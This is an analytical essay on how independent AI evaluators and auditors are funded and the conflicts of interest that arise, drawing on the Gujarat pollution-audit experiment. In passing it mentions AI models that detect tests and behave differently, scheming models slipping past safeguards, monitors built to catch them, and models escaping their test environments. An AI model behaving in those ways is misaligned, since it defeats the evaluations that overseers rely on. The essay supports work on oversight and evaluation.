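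In 2024 METR had revenue of $13.64m and spent $8.23m, according to the tax return in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and about half of the spending went on pay. The $5.4m surplus is a poor guide to how much METR could spare, because revenue can include gifts meant for later years. Some of the revenue may not have been new giving, because METR used to be part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc* lists among METR's 2024 funders.

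METR's largest announced gift came through the Audacious Project, a group of foundations and wealthy donors that funds a few large projects each year. In October 2024 it raised about $38m for Canary, a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17m, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which would cover roughly two years of spending at the 2024 level. This is more than METR's total 2024 revenue, so at least part of it must be recorded in other years' accounts.

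METR names many other supporters but gives no amounts. They include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, the UK government's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which includes money an employee tells a foundation to send. But METR uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

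### AVERI

AVERI, which ran the double-blind test of Google's model, launched in January 2026. Its co-founder Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he worked on policy. AVERI develops standards and tools for auditing frontier AI companies and runs pilot projects, but does not plan to sell audits.

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5m towards a target of $13m, which would pay for 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The full budget is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, the $7.5m would last about 14 months.

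AVERI's funders include Coefficient Giving, the nonprofits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them current executives. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor supplies a majority of the money. Five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have offered free use of their models. AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Brundage, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

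| Source of support | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from frontier AI companies | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Gifts from the companies' executives | Refuses them | Names only non-executives among current employees |
| Gifts from their other employees | Refuses them | Accepts them |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | Has offers from five companies |
| Governments | UK gift, small EU contract | Names none |

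### What the two rules protect

Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns $5m of its shares and gives an evaluator $100,000. If a critical report lowers the share price by 2%, she loses as much as she gave. She therefore has a financial reason to want a mild report, even though she isn't an executive. An employee of a competitor might prefer a harsh one. METR's rule prevents both conflicts from arising from employees' gifts.

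Accepting gifts from AI company employees but not executives protects against a narrower danger. An executive can offer an evaluator access to unreleased models, or withdraw it, so an executive's gift could become part of a bargain with the company. An engineer usually can't offer that access. Employees who donate to a watchdog may also be among their companies' sterner critics. Brundage told Kahn that AVERI's employee donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Encode, an advocacy group, refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier AI companies, but its *Donate* page says it has received gifts from rank-and-file employees at all of these companies who want their industry regulated.

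METR and AVERI have different rules partly because they do different work. METR publishes judgements about named companies, so a reader who distrusts its donors has reason to distrust its findings. AVERI mostly proposes how auditors should work, but it also tested Google's model and gave Google the findings confidentially, so outsiders cannot check whether it was lenient. Its proposals could also affect every frontier company, because a weak auditing standard would let all of them pass easily.

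METR used to be open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Its present rule is easier to explain to a sceptical reader, but METR loses donations from people who are unusually well informed about AI risk.

AVERI's funders have other interests too. One funder, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants audits to check whether companies follow them. Its business would probably benefit if auditing became common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, lists both the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, another AVERI donor, among its affiliations. These ties don't make the paper's argument wrong, but a rule about AI companies' employees doesn't cover donors who would gain from more auditing.

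Neither rule removes the companies' most direct source of influence, which is their control over access to their models. Free model use can't pay an evaluator's salaries, but a company can make an evaluation impossible by withdrawing access to an unreleased model. Donors could make METR somewhat less dependent by paying for ordinary access to public models, but they can't buy access to unreleased models because companies don't sell it.

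Donor funding may also subsidise private companies, which is a case against relying on it at all. FAR.AI, which tests models for manipulation, charges for its services to avoid this, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. If a donor spends $1m testing a model that earns its developer billions, the developer may save $1m. An auditor paid by the company avoids that subsidy but has a conflict of interest.

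### Donors with AI wealth

An evaluator that refuses gifts from AI companies' employees can still receive AI wealth from other donors. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation supports METR, made much of his fortune running Google, one of the companies METR has assessed. METR's rule, as stated to donors, doesn't mention investors or former employees. If an Anthropic researcher sells her shares, resigns and gives METR $1m, the gift apparently complies, which may be sensible because she no longer gains from a higher share price. But the gift apparently also complies if she resigns and keeps her shares, even though her financial interest is the same as before.

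Anthropic's share sales will make such cases more common. At the company's valuation in early 2026, its co-founders' pledges alone were worth more than 4,500 times what METR spent in 2024. METR's rule excludes gifts from co-founders who still work at Anthropic, and AVERI's practice of accepting gifts only from non-executives would exclude most of them too. If many of the field's new donors come from Anthropic, organisations that test Anthropic's models will find it harder to benefit from the new money than those that do other safety work.

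Money from employees of AI companies can also reach an evaluator through a pooled fund. Suppose a fund has $10m, including $2m from these employees, and gives an evaluator $1m. Without the employees' money, the fund would have had to cut $2m of grants, possibly including the evaluator's. This is true even if the fund keeps the employees' money in a separate account and pays the evaluator from the other $8m.

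Astralis solves this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees for the whole fund. It also takes nothing from governments or from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and that it is considering grants for overseeing AI companies. Its rule on donations should make it a particularly useful funder for METR. However, a donor outside the AI industry can still own a lot of AI shares, so the rule reduces conflicts of interest but doesn't eliminate them.

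Coefficient Giving has dealt with a related conflict in its own investments. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity as well as making grants, and it expects to make several more such investments in the coming years. On 22 October 2026 it announced that the shares will by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) rather than stay with Coefficient or Good Ventures, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies affected by the AI policies it supports. According to Manifund's summary of AMF's account, Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is uncertain.

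Giving the shares away prevents private profit, but Coefficient may still want the price to rise, because it cares about malaria and AMF can buy more mosquito nets if the shares rise in value. In the economists' model, a pure altruist would care about this money even though somebody else received it. The remaining conflict is probably small, and it ends when AMF sells the shares. The decision concerns companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in, and does not settle what Moskovitz should do with any AI shares he owns personally.

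### Relying on one funder

An evaluator that refuses money from AI company employees becomes more independent of the companies, but it may become more dependent on Coefficient. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $8m, with $5m (63%) from Coefficient, $2m from AI company employees and $1m from others. If it stops accepting the employees' gifts and cuts its budget to $6m, Coefficient's share rises to 83%. If Coefficient replaces the lost money instead, its share rises to 88%.

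Coefficient has no AI product to protect, so relying on its money is less worrying than relying on OpenAI's. But Coefficient also pays for a large share of the research that produces safeguards. An evaluator funded mainly by Coefficient might hesitate to report that a safeguard Coefficient had backed does not work. I know of no case where this has happened. Coefficient could also misjudge which risks need testing, and no other donor is large enough to pay for the tests it leaves out.

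The three organisations differ a lot in how much they depend on a single donor. Epoch AI gets nearly all its published donations from Coefficient. AVERI keeps every donor below half of its funding, although losing one who supplied 49% would still cause a crisis. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its supporters, though its list is incomplete. Coefficient has supported RAND's work on Canary with a gift of $10m over three years, according to a grant record copied by Longterm Wiki (2026).

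METR's record suggests that an evaluator can find substantial support outside AI safety funders. Its largest gift came through a group that also funds forensic anthropology and school meals. Such donors are valuable because their interest in METR doesn't depend on the priorities of AI safety funders. But METR had an unusually strong reputation, and a new evaluator may not be able to attract them.

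### Covering the overhead

An evaluator can attract reluctant small donors by having a large donor pay its overhead for the year. Once the evaluator has worked out that amount and the large donor has agreed to pay it, the evaluator can promise everyone else that their gifts will go entirely to projects. In the American mailing experiment, this offer raised more than offering to match gifts did.

However, covering overhead would solve only part of the problem for verification. Suppose an evaluator spends $8m a year, including $1.6m on overhead and $1m of project spending on lawyers and software maintenance. If the large donor pays the $1.6m, the evaluator must still raise the $1m, which donors may find just as unappealing. The large donor could pay for that too, leaving small donors to fund new tests. This division seems reasonable, but the evaluator would then depend on the large donor for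 the work that is hardest to fund elsewhere.

Neither METR nor AVERI advertises an arrangement like this. METR recommends that donors give through every.org, which deducts transaction fees and passes the gifts on in batches as unrestricted money (METR's *Why donate?*). METR would have to track small gifts separately before it could honestly promise that none of them paid for overhead. The tracking would add administrative work, and the restrictions would make the money less useful.

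### Pooled funds

A pooled fund can pay for work that its donors would not have picked themselves, because the fund's managers choose the grants. A donor who wants to make AI safer can help fund a data standard this way without finding it exciting.

Donors have already funded verification through pooled funds. METR has received money from funds run by Longview and by the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. Founders Pledge also used a pooled fund for its grants to FAR.AI, Apart and the EvalEval Coalition. The fund paid $400,000 towards FAR.AI's tests and $100,000 towards Apart's, and members added $100,000 to each. Founders Pledge mentions no such addition for EvalEval's dashboard. We would expect this pattern if fund managers were more willing than individual donors to pay for shared infrastructure, but three grants are too few to establish that, and the dashboard may not have needed more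 money.

Many pooled funds are not open to small donors. Longview's private funds accept gifts above $100,000, and Lightcone Commons wants donors to have some realistic chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. Longview's public Emerging Challenges Fund supported groups testing AI capabilities, but Manifund reports that Longview is closing it. When an evaluator relies on one pooled fund, a single group decides whether to renew its grant, even though the money comes from many donors.

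The Audacious Project has a similar weakness. It brings large donors together to support projects chosen through a common process, whereas Astralis's fund is a single account. One grantee told Fortune (2026) that the process was among the most rigorous things her group had ever done. Audacious gave no repeat support until 2026, when Last Mile Health, first funded in 2018, became one of the first groups to receive a second commitment. METR therefore can't count on another $17m when the first runs out.

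### Pledges with a threshold

A donor may also hesitate for fear of being the only one to pay. An organiser can reduce this risk by collecting pledges that become binding only if they add up to a set target. The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a scheme of this kind in 1989.

Suppose five donors, like the evaluators in the earlier example, want to fund a shared testing tool that costs $1m and is worth $300,000 to each of them. If each pledges $200,000, the pledges exactly meet the $1m threshold, and each donor gets something worth $300,000 for $200,000. A donor who cuts her pledge by even a dollar loses the tool, so she has no reason to cut it. Without the threshold, she might hold back in the hope that they would make up the difference, or pay and find that the others hadn't paid enough.

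Another stable outcome is that nobody pledges anything. A single donor can't change this by pledging $300,000, because the total would still be far below $1m. Bagnoli and Lipman used a stricter definition of equilibrium to rule out such failures, and showed that donors will then fund a project whenever it is worth more to them together than it costs. The intuition is that a pledge costs nothing if the others don't join, so it is worth making if there is any chance that they will.

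This result assumes that donors know how much each of them values the project. In practice, donors can understate this and wait for someone else to pledge more. The threshold also doesn't determine how much each donor pays. Three donors could pledge $300,000 each and a fourth $100,000, while the fifth gets the tool for free. Arguing over the split could cause the same delay that the scheme was meant to prevent.

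Pledges that depend on reaching a funding threshold also suit only projects that are useless until fully funded. AVERI could start with 58% of its $13m target. If its donors' pledges had depended on reaching the full amount, it would have had no money at its launch. Such pledges are a poor fit for software maintenance too, because the cost recurs every year and the organiser would have to collect new pledges each time.

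A version of this idea has been used in AI safety, though not specifically for verification. When Lightcone Commons launched, Tallinn offered $10m on condition that other funders gave $10m. The other contributions on its tentative list already totalled more than $14m. Only Tallinn's pledge had this condition, so the other donors did not get the protection that Bagnoli and Lipman's scheme would have given them.

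### Prizes

A donor who offers a prize describes the result she wants, chooses judges and pays whoever achieves it. She does not have to predict which team will succeed or look at its overhead ratio. Her money also buys a visible achievement, which an ordinary grant for verification may not.

Prizes may suit donors from AI companies too. *AI safety prizes* argues that having employees fund a prize with clear criteria and outside judges reduces, but does not remove, the reputational problem of taking their money. The post's leading candidate for a prize is technology for checking how data centres use their chips, because a sponsor can specify in detail what the devices should do. The employees could still influence what gets tested by choosing the subject of the prize.

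The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has run a prize for verification work. Its SafeBench competition, sponsored by Schmidt Sciences, awarded $250,000 to eight new benchmarks out of nearly 100 submissions, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Three winners received $50,000 each, the other five received $20,000 on average, and more than 90% of submissions received nothing.

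Prizes mostly help teams that can pay for the work themselves or find a grant first. Cybench, one of the three top winners, also had support from Coefficient. The benchmark is useful, but it may not have existed without the grant. A prize for creating a test also gives nobody a reason to maintain it after the prize is paid.

SFF's prize for inspections between frontier AI companies is much larger. It rewards people for starting "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections. Before a model is released, these inspections look for security risks such as leaks from a company or the model escaping its test environment. People from competing companies help inspect because they have the technical knowledge to find problems. An independent party supervises, which gives outsiders some assurance that the competitors are not going easy on each other.

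Tallinn will contribute at least $5m to the prize, and up to another $5m to match other funders' money. SFF gives the matching rate as 1:2 and the prize as $5m to $20m. These figures are consistent if he adds $1 for every $2 from others, since $10m from them would bring in his second $5m and raise the total to $20m. Each dollar from another donor would then add $1.50 to the prize. The prize has no deadline, and organisers can ask SFF in advance whether their plans qualify. SFF will also consider grants to support possible inspections, which helps because prizes usually pay only after the work is done.

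The harder problem is getting companies to agree. Even $20m is about 0.01% of what the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth at the end of 2025, so the prize is unlikely to persuade a company that fears losing trade secrets or exposing a serious failure. It could still matter to a nonprofit willing to spend a year negotiating between companies. Because the prize rewards starting inspections, two companies could agree to a superficial inspection that suits them both, so donors would need to check that the first ones are thorough.

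## Verification paid for by AI companies and governments

AI companies have far more money than the donors who fund METR and AVERI, and they profit from their models, so it seems fair for them to pay to have those models checked. But an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to please its client. Suppose a company pays an auditor $1m a year, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing next year's contract from 20% to 40%. An honest but harsh report would then cost the auditor $200,000 in expected income, even if its fee doesn't depend on what it finds.

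Most audits work this way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. They ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to see what happens when it doesn't.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires the auditor, who measures its pollution three times a year and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards, which limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

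Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

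1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
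4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the study, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories still under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

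| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that backchecks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings of all pollutants that auditors reported as legal, compared with backchecks | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the backchecks found there.

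The improvement came from the same firms reporting differently, rather than from hiring more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

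The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average reduction is less certain, because it depends partly on a few factories with extreme readings under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

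Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the reform's four parts only as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests this part mattered. The parts also support one another. A flat fee does little if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements.

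### What carries over to AI

The flat fee would be the easiest part to copy. An AI company could pay a fixed sum into an account that somebody else controls, and the auditor would receive the same amount whatever it found. Random assignment is harder, because there are only a handful of frontier companies and not many more organisations able to assess them. An auditor also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries like this. An outside body could still choose the auditor, even if not at random.

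Backchecks would work for some tests but not others. If an evaluator reports that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, a second evaluator can rerun a random fifth of the tasks on the same version of the model. A judgement that a company's safeguards would catch a scheming model is much harder to backcheck, because two competent teams could examine the same evidence and disagree. AI also has no equivalent of Gujarat's dust limit, a single number that everyone measures the same way.

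Tests are also less reliable when the subject can tell it is being tested. Factory managers knew when the auditor was coming and could run their plants more cleanly that day, which is one reason to make backchecks unannounced. An AI model may detect a test and behave differently, so evaluators have to disguise their tests or inspect the model's reasoning, which requires the company's help.

The effect on pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, so a heavy polluter had a lot to lose from an honest report. In the United States, a bad report on an AI model mostly threatens the company's reputation. Lawsuits might provide some of the missing penalty. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", and he said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 such incidents, according to ITPro's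 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors, who competed on price to supply paperwork that nobody trusted. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff joined because they worry about AI. Their reputations are also valuable, because a few organisations do most of the evaluations. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but say recent American history suggests that this is not enough without oversight. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit than of how much this has happened in AI.

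### Companies as customers

OpenAI offers to pay everyone who assesses its models, either in money or in free use of the models, though some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but assessors still have an interest in being hired again.

The same document prints excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, in which the assessor is a "Supplier". A supplier must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing its research, and OpenAI treats the supplier's findings about unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published assessments after such a review. But the contract wording also allows OpenAI to refuse approval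 for other reasons.

The best-known dispute over company money concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch published it in November 2024 and disclosed that OpenAI had funded it in December, when OpenAI announced o3's score of 25%. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who funded the benchmark. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them.

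Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, but others had less reason to trust the score because the company had paid for the test, seen most of the answers and then announced its own result. Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for openness, and arranged to withhold some solutions from OpenAI so that it could check for cheating.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data. Its public client list includes OpenAI, which paid for work on FrontierMath and a later audit of the benchmark's data, as well as Google DeepMind and xAI, for which it evaluated models. It charges at least as much as industry consultants and asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

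Disclosure lets readers judge a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, partly so that it will have more money if AI advances quickly. So its reserves grow when the industry it measures does well, regardless of who pays for a particular benchmark.

### A pool run by the industry

When several companies pool their money, an evaluator is less closely tied to any one of them. The AI industry created such a pool, the AI Safety Fund, in October 2023. Its contributors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10m.

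In its latest round, the fund chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals and gave them more than $5m in total, or about $450,000 each on average. Several grants paid for verification, including the benchmark and agent evaluations already mentioned. The Frontier Model Forum also lists a project by Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming AI agents, and one by Faculty to automate attacks on models' biosecurity safeguards.

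An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, first administered the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over. The Forum's members are AI companies, so the fund lost the separation between payers and managers that made Gujarat's pool useful. The remaining money will go to narrow research projects on urgent problems. Neither of the Forum's accounts mentions new contributions.

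The sum was also tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic alone provided half as much, $5m, for a programme to fund tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. The grantees work independently and publish their tests for any developer to use. A public test is harder for the funder to influence than a confidential audit, though Anthropic still chose the subject.

### Evaluators inside the companies

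On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded" evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These outsiders would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff.

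Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September: the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's share would average $200m a year, about 24 times what METR spent in 2024, though "building capacity" may cover much more than assessing Anthropic's own models.

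Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Until then, it wants to try different arrangements, including pilots in which nonprofits such as METR use their own funds.

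Accenture's partnership with Anthropic may be a larger conflict of interest than its fee. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If Accenture reported a serious flaw in Claude, it would be criticising a product it helps to sell. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

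METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, is much closer to what Amodei promised. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic staff may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legal advice and model design. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may redact information in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

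METR takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, so its donors presumably cover the cost. Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among the conditions an evaluator of advanced models should meet. METR fits that description well, but Accenture does not, because Anthropic pays it and does business with it.

Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the top level, which allows the most freedom. Organisations at the middle level can publish without permission, but those at the bottom, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval first.

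These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That might protect secrets, but a commercial evaluator would then depend on a single client for its income from embedded work.

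### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws mainly on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes their terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
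| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These are serious investigations by capable organisations, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But the assessors have much less access than an employee does. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team,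 they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Under Gujarat's old system, a factory could choose its audit firm, but OpenAI can influence which individual auditors are chosen and whom they interview.

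Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them said colleagues now fear speaking to evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. An assessor that relies on interviews will learn less if employees believe that talking to evaluators could get them fired, whether or not that is true.

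It isn't clear who pays for all four assessments. OpenAI has a standing offer of payment that would cover them, but METR would refuse it. Goodfire is a company rather than a charity, and thezvi thinks its arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn. An assessor that might be bought by the company it is assessing has a much larger conflict of interest than any fee would create.

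Anthropic gave six METR researchers broad access to the company, while OpenAI gave METR access to one training run. METR takes no money from either company, so the difference comes from what each was willing to allow.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still be constrained in what it says. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR admits that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety. METR had no power to make companies take part, so one that disliked being ranked last could decline next time. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer rules about what companies must disclose.

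### Public testing bodies

Governments can pay for tests without money from AI companies or donors. The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100m of public money, far more than any nonprofit evaluator had. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had much less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10m for it, less than METR's $17m share of a single philanthropic gift that year.

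The EU's AI Office pays outside organisations for some of its expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9m, covering risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. METR has a contract of this kind to advise the office on loss of control, and Epoch AI lists technical consultations for it in 2026. These contracts give evaluators income from a client that doesn't sell AI models, but €9m spread over several risks and years would not support many organisations.

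Public money does not guarantee access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes early testing with the American and British institutes under voluntary agreements. A company could withdraw from these, as it could end its cooperation with METR. The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's arrangement is the closest of those discussed here to that of Gujarat's regulator, which could act on what its auditors found.

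Governments also have their own interests, so a testing body that answers to ministers can come under pressure not to embarrass a leading domestic company such as OpenAI, even if it is independent of that company. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. Under a new administration in 2025, it dropped "safety" from its name, as the British institute had done a few months earlier. The White House accord of September 2026 encouraged AI companies to work with an independent auditor but did not require it, and CNBC reports that President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

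### Laws that require audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. A law like this would give auditors steadier work than voluntary agreements, because a company could not cancel the audit after a bad year. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and Illinois will create a larger market with the same conflict of interest if each AI developer hires and pays its own auditor, as companies nearly always do when the law requires an audit. The quality of the audits will then depend on whether anyone checks the auditors' work and punishes those who get it wrong.

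Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for organisations that carry out AI verification. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. Developers would have chosen their certifier and presumably paid its fees, so a certifier could have attracted customers by being lenient. The main safeguard was the attorney general's power to withdraw a certifier's licence.

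As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol on a public register and given people a way to report misconduct. A register could exclude the worst auditors, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat already certified its auditors and could strike them off, but this did not keep their reports honest.

The California bills, in that form, and the Illinois duty each lack at least one of the changes that Duflo and colleagues tested. To copy Gujarat's reform, a law would need to let a public body choose the auditor, pay a fixed fee from a common fund and have someone else repeat part of the audit.

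### Comparing the sources of money

A common fund could come from a compulsory levy. Suppose auditing every frontier company costs $100m a year, and the law splits the bill in proportion to revenue. A company with 40% of the industry's revenue pays $40m whether its auditor is strict or lenient, so it can't save money by choosing a lenient one. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and American national banks pay for them through compulsory fees.

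The Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves and the factories under the new system got their audits for free. Companies that had to pay $100m a year would have a strong interest in who ran the fund, and might lobby for managers who would choose lenient auditors.

| Who pays | Independence | Access | Scale | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | High, unless donors own AI shares | Whatever the company allows | METR spent $8.2m in 2024 | Grants usually last a few years |
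| The AI company | Low, since it can hire someone else | Whatever the company allows | At least $1bn over five years from Anthropic | The company can stop paying |
| A compulsory levy | Depends on who runs the fund | Depends on the law behind it | Can grow with the industry | High while the law lasts |
| Government | High from companies, lower from politicians | Voluntary in Britain and America, a legal right in the EU | £100m to start in Britain, up to $10m in America in 2024 | Depends on budgets and elections |

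Companies have the most money of the four, but paying the auditor directly gives them the most influence over it. Donors avoid that problem but provide much less money. A levy could collect money from companies while someone independent chooses the auditor, but no AI levy exists yet, so its row describes how one should work.

An auditor's access to a company depends less on who pays the auditor than on the law. If a law gave auditors the right to enter, the company would have to admit them whether they were funded by donors or by a levy.
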